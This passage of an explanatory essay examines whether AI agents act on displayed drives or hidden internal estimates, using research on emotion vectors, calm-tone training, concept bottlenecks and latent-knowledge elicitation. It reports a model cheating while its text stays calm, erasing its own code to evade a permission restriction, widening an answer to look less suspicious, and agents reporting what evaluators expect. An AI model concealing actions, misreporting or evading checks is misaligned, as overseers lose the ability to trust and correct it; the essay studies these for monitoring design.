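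This is only a partial case of divergence between a displayed drive and a hidden estimate. Nobody built a desperation variable into Claude, and its text was not designed to report one. The text was a display only in that people read it for clues to the model's motives. The researchers also separated the pattern from the text by steering the model, rather than by training it and then changing its conditions. Steering can produce internal activity that would never occur in normal use.

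In the unsteered examples that Anthropic has described in most detail, the text did show the emotion. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, or technical report, on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one transcript from it, a tool that the model needed to answer a simple question returned no output. The model tried 847 times, with increasingly exotic workarounds, while the reading for "desperate" gradually rose. Its code comments included "# This is getting desperate". In another transcript, the model tried to prove an unprovable inequality and wrote "ugh" and "I'm stuck" several times as the reading climbed.

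Anthropic reports that when the model kept failing, negative emotion often appeared in both its text and its internal activity. It does not report how often only the internal activity changed, so cheating while the text stays calm could be common in ordinary use or could result almost entirely from steering.

### Desperation, or a situation with few options left

Claude's cheating while its text stayed composed has also led to a dispute about what the "desperate" vector represents. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) argues that if desperation had caused the cheating, adding more of it should have made the text look desperate. Peiris proposes instead that the network represents the situation, such as an agent running out of options, and that the emotion vector captures this because people tend to describe such situations in emotional language.

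The composed text is not decisive evidence, since a desperate person can also write calmly. But the account fits the transcript of the unprovable inequality. The "desperate" reading dropped when the model settled on proving a trivial version, which let it finish without solving the problem. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it confidently presented a final proof that was wrong.

Either kind of representation could lead to cheating for a reason the text does not show. The difference matters more to anyone who wants to use the vectors as a better display of the model's internal state. Anthropic suggests monitoring them during training and use, so that a spike in desperation or panic could prompt people to look more closely at the model's outputs. Peiris points out that in other experiments from the system card, vectors for pleasant emotions made destructive actions more common, while vectors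 for unpleasant ones made them less common. Monitoring only for desperation could therefore miss destructive actions.

The system card also describes two episodes of concealment. In one, the model got around a restriction on its permissions with code that erased itself. In the other, it widened a confidence interval so that its answer would look less suspicious. Anthropic examined both with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity into simpler components, and found active components related to concealment. It did not report readings from the emotion vectors, which Peiris proposes taking. If those readings were flat while the concealment components were active, emotion-based monitoring would miss some of the behaviour that most needs watching.

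The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross object to calling the patterns emotions. Fear in people narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and its pattern in the brain varies from one occasion to another. They argue that a consistent "afraid" vector looks more like knowledge of a concept. Their objection concerns whether Claude has emotions, and it does not undermine the steering results, because a learned concept can also change what a model does.

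### Training a model to look calm

Anthropic warns that training a model to produce less emotional text might leave the internal patterns in place and teach the model to mask them, a form of deception that could spread to other behaviour. The steering results make this plausible because they show that cheating can increase without emotional outbursts. The researchers did not test the warning directly, since they did not train Claude to suppress anything.

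A month earlier, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, had tested a version of this concern on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. When users repeatedly rejected its answers to unsolvable number puzzles, Gemma often became self-critical or broke down into apologies and sad faces. The researchers made 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies and trained Gemma to prefer the calm one in each pair. Across their evaluations, the share of replies that scored at least 5 out of 10 for frustration fell from 35 to 0.3 per cent. Another language model assigned the scores, which were not always strict; one "calm" reply that included the words "I feel terrible" scored 0.

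They then looked for evidence that the training had changed more than Gemma's wording. Training only the last 20 layers did too little, while training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training every layer. If Gemma had only learned to choose different words just before output, training the final layers might have been enough.

Their other test translated activity in the middle layers into scores for words in Gemma's vocabulary, then averaged the scores for about 1,200 emotion-related tokens. In one frustrated conversation, the original model's anger score averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first reply. When the trained model processed the same conversation, no negative emotion's score exceeded 0.2.

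This is evidence against hidden distress in Gemma, but the test measures how strongly the middle layers favour emotional words. It could miss a state that favours very few of them, as the one behind Claude's composed cheating might. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect when the only check is the tone of the text. They also found that the training did not help Gemma recover once a conversation had become highly distressed. When the trained model continued such replies, 38 per cent of its continuations still scored 5 or more.

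The choice of pairs may matter too. Gemma learned from calm and frustrated replies to puzzles. A model that also had a reason to hide its frustration, such as a penalty for admitting it, might learn something different. Soligo and colleagues think the risk could grow in more capable models and recommend preventing the instability earlier in training.

Internal readings could become unreliable in a similar way. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that a developer who relies on a model's self-reports and emotion representations could end up optimising for those measurements. If training had pushed down the "desperate" reading, a low reading would be no more trustworthy than calm text.

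### Results on open models

Replications have supported the existence of the emotion vectors more clearly than their effects on behaviour. The main axis of variation among Claude's vectors runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and has a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.72 in a version of Gemma 2 27B that had not been trained as an assistant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reported peak correlations of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B.

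The results for arousal, or how intense an emotion is, depended more on the method. Van der Ben and colleagues found correlations with human ratings of up to 0.45 with stories written by Gemma, but only up to 0.21 with stories written by Apertus. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.67, close to the 0.66 for Claude, but only with the full set of 171 emotions and in later layers. Neither replication tested whether the vectors influence what a model does.

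Other researchers have steered open models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that all nine models responded in the expected direction to vectors such as "calm" and "desperate", but the reported changes are in activation of the target emotion, not in decisions such as whether to cheat. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* found that steering Llama 3.1 8B had a strong effect on its preferences, but with the opposite sign from Claude's. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.962, compared with 0.85 in the original. A vector that detects an emotion well may therefore push behaviour in the wrong direction when added to the network.

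Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, extracted a direction for pain from 25 open-weight models, with controls for fear, sadness and other negative states. They then gave Qwen 2.5 models buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model's weights or the model's own weights. Steered and fine-tuned models pressed these buttons in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, compared with 0 to 5 per cent for unsteered ones, even when pressing them brought no benefit. Like the cheating results, this shows that an internal pattern can change actions when researchers impose it, but not how often the same pattern causes harmful choices by itself.

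### Agents given a written mood

A developer can also write a drive variable into a language model's prompt, with a line such as "hunger: 80 out of 100". *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) reports that emotional context can alter an agent's decisions over a series of steps, even when nobody intends to manipulate the agent. No published experiment appears to have given an agent a written hunger or mood score that contradicted its situation.

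The closest result comes from how Soligo and colleagues collected their calm replies. While giving Gemma impossible puzzles and rejecting its answers, they told it, "You're naturally calm and centered when working through problems", and added reassurance to each follow-up message. This calming text lowered average frustration from 4.3 to 2 but did not fully override the situation, as 10.5 per cent of replies still scored 5 or more. However, the researchers measured what Gemma wrote, not which actions it chose, and the reassurance did more than describe its mood.

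Impossible coding tasks would allow a more direct experiment. Researchers could train a model on tasks where a written desperation score rises with each failed attempt, then hold the score at 5 out of 100 while the model keeps failing. If cheating and the "desperate" vector's activation both rose anyway, the model would seem to be responding to its own estimate of the situation. The researchers could then hold the activation at its earlier level with steering. If cheating then fell, that would be evidence that the model had been acting on the desperation the vector measures while its written score stayed at 5.

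## How to test which motive an agent acts on, and how to design for it

Holding a written desperation score at 5 while the evidence for desperation grows is a conflict test. Engineers could run the same kind of test on the warehouse robot that left its shelf with 20 on its panel, in six steps:

1. List every input that could reveal the need. Besides the hunger number, the robot has a clock, a count of wheel turns, a camera that sometimes shows the charging point, and a memory that could replace any of these.
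2. Probe for a hidden estimate. Train a probe to read the hunger that elapsed time implies, using episodes where this differs from the hunger number. If the two always matched, the probe could be reading either.
3. Change the displayed drive alone. Give the network a different hunger number and keep everything else the same.
4. Change the other evidence alone. Move the clock forward, for example, and leave the hunger number as it was.
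5. Make them conflict in both directions, with a low number beside evidence of great hunger and a high number beside evidence of little.
6. Intervene on the suspected internal estimate. Keep all the inputs fixed, steer the pattern that the probe found, and see whether the robot leaves sooner or later.

### Calculating reliance

Suppose the engineers set the hunger number to 20 or 80, and set the clock so that elapsed time implies a hunger of 20 or 80. They run 100 trials of each combination beside the same half-stocked shelf and count how often the robot leaves to charge. These rates are invented:

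| Hunger number | Time implies 20 | Time implies 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 70% |
| 80 | 20% | 90% |

Raising the hunger number from 20 to 80 adds 16 percentage points in the first column and 20 in the second, an average of 18. Changing the time adds 66 points in the first row and 70 in the second, an average of 68, so the robot relies on time almost four times as much as on its displayed drive.

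Training produced only the two matching combinations. The rate rises from 4 to 90 per cent between them, and this 86-point rise is the sum of the two reliances. The conflicting combinations give the difference between the reliances, 70 − 20 = 50 points. A robot with the 70 and 20 reversed would have behaved identically in training. With 100 trials per combination, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points. With ten trials it would be 19, too large to measure a smaller gap.

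Step 6 shows how much of the effect of time passes through the suspected estimate. Suppose the hunger number is 20 and time implies 80. The engineers steer the pattern down to the level it has when time implies 20, and the rate falls from 70 to 15 per cent. Changing the time would have lowered the rate to 4 per cent. The pattern therefore accounts for 55 of the 66 points of time's effect, or 83 per cent.

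### How probes and ablations can mislead

A probe can find information that the policy ignores. If the hunger agent in the worked example had weights of 1 and 0, it would not rely on elapsed time at all, but a probe could still read elapsed time perfectly from its inputs. Trained networks also retain information that their task doesn't require. Almudévar and colleagues trained image classifiers on two sets of artificial pictures, each with a factor that was irrelevant to the correct answer. Knowing the internal activity of ordinary networks still removed 11 per cent of the uncertainty about that factor in one set and 43 per cent in the other.

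The choice of probe can also affect the result. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) measured unintended information in artificial data and found that the measurement's stability depended on the classifier. A probe that finds nothing may be too simple, so engineers should try several before ruling out a hidden estimate.

An ablation removes a signal, often by setting it to zero. But a hunger number of zero means that the robot's battery is full, so setting it to zero changes the signal instead of removing it. Other replacement values may never have occurred in training, and the network's behaviour may then change because the input is unfamiliar. It is safer to swap in readings from other episodes, start with small conflicts, and check that the robot still stocks shelves normally. Even then, the combination of readings may be new to the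 network.

A backup route can hide a signal's role. Suppose a different robot leaves whenever either signal implies a hunger above 50. When both imply 80, lowering only the hunger number or only the time changes nothing, because the other still makes the robot leave. An engineer who ran only these two tests would conclude that neither signal matters. The full table would show that the robot stays only when both are low. Hayes's forager tests have this weakness because they removed two energy routes separately but never together.

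Steering has a similar problem, because a pattern may carry more than one kind of information. Almudévar and colleagues found that setting several concepts in a network to their correct values could make its final answers less accurate. They attribute this to other information in the same units. For the same reason, it is unclear exactly what the "desperate" vector in Claude represents. Steering with unrelated patterns of the same strength would at least show whether any disturbance has a similar effect.

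### Varying the drive independently of its cues

Designers can keep hunger from matching elapsed time by training the robot on several floors, starting some days with a half-empty battery, and varying how much power the motors use. The same elapsed time would then correspond to many levels of hunger.

In the worked example, where one situation in 200 was mismatched, gradient descent needed about 2,900 steps to halve the remaining error. It would need about 33 if hunger and the hunger implied by time each varied evenly and independently from 0 to 1.

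The real need has to vary along with the displayed number. If designers scrambled the hunger number while the battery still drained at a steady rate, elapsed time would predict the battery's charge better than the number, and the network would learn during training to ignore the number.

The network might also learn a better estimate rather than stop using one. If the camera shows the floor, the network could combine time with floor type to predict the charge accurately on every floor in training. The robot would then fail only when something else changed, such as the age of its battery. Designers therefore have to guess which cues a network might combine, and they will probably miss some.

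### Searching for situations that expose a wrong goal

Minimax-regret training automates part of that search. *Regret* is the gap between the best score possible in a situation and the score that the present policy gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here *V* is the expected score of policy π in situation θ. One algorithm, the adversary, looks for situations with high regret, and another trains the policy on them. Invented scores for the warehouse robot show why this helps:

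| Warehouse | Best possible score | Robot that follows time | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough floor | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Smooth floor | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| No working charging point | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If one training day in 200 is on a smooth floor and the rest on rough floors, a robot that follows time loses only 0.2 points a day on average, a loss so small that ordinary training may never correct it. An adversary that selects for high regret would choose the smooth floor repeatedly. One that selects for low scores would choose the warehouse with no working charging point, where the robot has nothing to learn.

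Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the method in three maze tasks on a 13-by-13 grid. In the first, cheese usually lay in the top-left corner. In the second, it usually lay on a dish, and the dish appeared in six input channels, which made it an easy cue to learn. The third was their version of the keys-and-chests game. In each task, they varied what share of the training mazes separated the true goal from the proxy, from 0.001 to 10 per cent, and tested the agents on mazes that mostly separated them.

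Ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes needed a share of about 10 per cent to produce the intended behaviour in the corner and keys tasks, and 1 per cent in the dish task. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded at 1 per cent. The strongest combination both edited and replayed mazes, and used a graph algorithm to calculate the best possible score in each one. It was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero.

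Designers rarely know the best possible score, so a practical version estimates it from the highest score the agent has achieved in that maze. In the keys task, the editing method with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Agents seldom achieve a high score by chance in a maze with ten keys and only three chests, so the estimate can be too low and make a bad policy look nearly optimal.

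The adversary must also be able to produce the revealing situation. When the share was zero, the editing method succeeded only if its edits could introduce mazes that separated the two goals. In a warehouse simulator with a fixed rate of battery drain, the adversary would never expose the robot's reliance on time, however long it searched.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best score under any mix of the available situations. The proof assumes that the policy can observe the whole situation, and the method needs a reliable reward even in rare cases. The guarantee covers only scores, so a hidden estimate that caused only a few needless trips could remain if those trips lowered the score by less than ε, and the panel would still show the wrong reason for them.

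### Forcing the need through the display

Sole-route wiring is meant to make the display trustworthy by letting need affect action only through the drive variable. The closest well-studied design is the concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then computes its answer from them. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) points out that some systems built on language models have the same structure. The model answers fixed questions, and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an agent may take its next action.

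The main weakness of the design is *leakage*, which means that a concept's unit can carry information beyond the concept itself. A hunger unit might output 70.0 in the morning and 70.4 in the evening for the same battery charge. The panel rounds both to 70, but the policy receives the unrounded values and can learn to charge only in the evening.

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measure leakage for each concept with the formula

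$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\max\bigl(0,\ I(\hat c;y)-I(c;y)\bigr)}{H(y)}$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, $I(\hat c;y)$ is how much of it the network's unit removes, and $I(c;y)$ is how much the true concept removes. If a robot charges on half of all occasions, the uncertainty about its action is 1 bit. If true hunger removes 0.4 bits of that and the hunger unit removes 0.7, the leakage is 0.3.

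They compared soft bottlenecks, which pass on continuous values, with hard ones, which pass on only a yes or no for each concept. The table gives the percentage of pictures each kind of model classified correctly.

| Pictures | Ordinary network | Soft bottlenecks | Hard bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 73 | 70–74 | 72–73 |
| Pascal-Part | 89 | 80–83 | 52–70 |
| PartImageNet | 77 | 71–75 | 9–10 |

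PartImageNet has labels for only 40 parts, but models must sort its images into 158 classes. A model given the true part labels reached about 12 per cent accuracy, so the soft models must have got most of their accuracy from other information. Every bottleneck model identified the parts with at least 98 per cent accuracy, so checking the displayed concepts would have revealed nothing wrong. The hard models leaked almost nothing. On the bird pictures, where the concepts were sufficient, blocking leakage barely reduced accuracy.

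Almudévar and colleagues keep the continuous values but penalize information that the concept does not explain. In one set of artificial pictures, the named concepts left out a factor that helped determine the answer. The table shows how much of the uncertainty about that factor the concept units removed.

| Model | Uncertainty removed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% |
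| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% |

The penalty works, but designers have to choose its strength. Alshami and colleagues tested the same method on PartImageNet, where it scored 72 per cent. That is about six times what the true labels allow, so the method must still have been leaking information.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is benign because real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a model confined to them may be too inaccurate to use. The paper proposes training the model to answer well when people set all the concepts by hand, so that it responds properly to corrections while still using the leaked information. This is a good argument if the aims are accuracy and correctability. It helps less when the display is supposed to explain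 the action, and Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that nobody can fully reconstruct a model's reasoning from an incomplete set of concepts.

A robot needs information besides hunger to decide when to charge, such as the distance to the charging point and the work left to do. Designers could give it a second, labelled channel for this information, much as Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding a variable for whatever the concepts leave out. Engineers could then measure how much the robot relies on each channel. But the second channel could still carry information about hunger, so the designers would have to choose its contents carefully.

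Even without leakage, the displayed value can come from the wrong evidence. Alshami and colleagues used attribution maps to see which parts of a picture supported each concept. On PartImageNet, only about 16 per cent of the positive evidence for a part lay on that part. A learned hunger unit might similarly get its value from the clock instead of the battery gauge. The panel would then show the robot's real motive but the wrong battery level. A fixed formula that calculates hunger from the battery gauge avoids this problem.

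### A separate module for each drive

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, split the policy into one network per drive instead of narrowing its inputs. Their agent moves around a grid with four resources and has to keep four internal levels near a set point of 5. Each network learns only from its own drive's reward and scores every possible action. The agent adds up the scores and usually takes the action with the highest total.

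This makes each drive's contribution easy to see. In an invented example, the hunger module scores charging at 3 and working at 1, while the work module scores them at 0 and 1.5. Charging wins by a total of 3 to 2.5, and the hunger module gives it a 2-point advantage. If the hunger number was only 20, engineers would know to investigate the hunger module. In a single network, they would first have to find the hunger-related activity.

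Halfway through 30,000 training steps, Dulberg and colleagues clamped one internal level at 20, a value the agents had never encountered. The modular agent kept the other three levels stable, but a single network with about the same number of parameters lost control of them and did not clearly recover. An artificial reading can therefore disturb behaviour unrelated to the need being tested.

The modules are only partly separate, because each receives the agent's whole local view and all four internal levels. A hunger module could therefore learn its own estimate of hunger from the surroundings or from another level. Giving each module only its own level would make this harder, although the hunger module would still need information about where the food was. Dulberg and colleagues did not test cases where an internal level conflicted with other evidence about the same need, so their experiment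 shows robustness to one unusual reading but does not test where each module's preferences come from.

### What correct labels leave open

An agent could also be trained to state its needs in words. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, show that correct feedback does not guarantee honest answers, which they define as answers that give the value the agent considers most likely.

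Suppose staff ask the warehouse robot how hungry it is and reward answers that match their own judgement, which they base on the battery gauge. Let *D* be the robot's answer, *Y* its true hunger and *E* the staff's judgement. In training the gauge always works, so *E* = *Y*. Two goals then earn the same reward:

- Give the true hunger, *D* = *Y*.
- Give the answer that the staff would accept, *D* = *E*.

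Later the gauge sticks at full. The robot could infer from its slowing motors that it is hungry, and an honest robot would report this. A robot with the second goal would report that it is full, because the staff would believe the gauge. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an *evaluation simulator*.

The proof follows the same steps. An evaluation simulator is optimal in every training situation, so a training method that accepts any optimal agent may produce one. The theorem relies on these assumptions:

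- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere.
- The reward depends only on things the developers can observe.
- For all the developers know, training could produce any agent that performs optimally on the training situations.
- The questions concern the values of variables that the agent and the developers both recognise.

The theorem shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but not how likely that is. A second, stronger theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator.

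New training situations can rule out particular simulators. Designers could make the staff's gauge stick during some training episodes, measure the true charge with a laboratory instrument, and reward answers that match the instrument. A robot that predicted what the staff believed would then lose reward, but one that predicted the instrument's reading would not. If the instrument could also fail, the theorem would apply again. Each added situation reduces the range of cases in which the robot could mislead people, but cannot prove that none remain.

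Probes and steering tests, which use evidence from inside the network, might also distinguish two agents that give the same answers but have different motives. The impossibility result does not rule this out, because it covers only training methods that depend on behaviour alone. Friedl and colleagues propose feedback from these internal tests as future work but do not evaluate it. Such feedback would have the weaknesses already described, and training against a probe's readings could teach the network to change the readings without changing its motives. Designers could also limit what training can produce, for instance by using a fixed formula instead of a learned reporter to generate the report. The policy could still act on a different estimate.

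### Obeying or overriding a faulty gauge

Making an agent follow its display causes problems when the display is wrong. Friedl and colleagues describe a weather-reporting system whose wind gauge has jammed and always reads zero. If its reward depends on the actual weather, a capable system should ignore the gauge and infer the wind from its other measurements. A strict bottleneck would prevent this.

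Errors also accumulate when a decision depends on many readings. In one benchmark from Skirzyński and colleagues, a model accepts a Sudoku board only if the board passes all 27 rule checks. If each check were independently wrong 1 per cent of the time, the model would reject about 24 per cent of valid boards. At the same error rate, a robot that could work only when all 27 of its readings were normal would stop needlessly just as often.

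Suppose the warehouse robot's gauge fails on one day in 500, and obeying it that day loses 200 minutes because the robot runs out of charge. Obeying the gauge then loses an average of 0.4 minutes a day. Suppose also that the hidden estimate is badly wrong on one day in 20, and following it that day loses 10 minutes in needless trips. Overriding the gauge then loses an average of 0.5 minutes a day, so the two designs lose about the same amount of time. After the move to a smooth floor, the estimate is wrong every day, and overriding the gauge loses 10 minutes a day, 25 times as much as obeying it.

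The balance changes if a dead battery is dangerous. If running out is as bad as losing 2,000 minutes, obeying the gauge loses the equivalent of 4 minutes a day, even though the gauge rarely fails. The robot could instead act on whichever signal implies greater hunger. Suppose the estimate's errors are independent of gauge faults, and that half are too high and half too low. The robot would then run out only when the gauge stuck at full and the estimate was also too low, about one day in 20,000. It would lose the equivalent of 0.1 minutes a day to dead batteries, plus about 0.25 minutes to needless trips.

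Designers could also build a second estimate of hunger, display it beside the first, and have the robot call for help when the two differ widely. If each call took two minutes and caught every fault, the calls would take about 0.1 minutes a day on the old floor. On the smooth floor they would take two minutes a day until someone corrected the estimate, but staff would learn about the problem on the first day. Engineers would still need the conflict test, because the network could act on a third estimate that isn't displayed.
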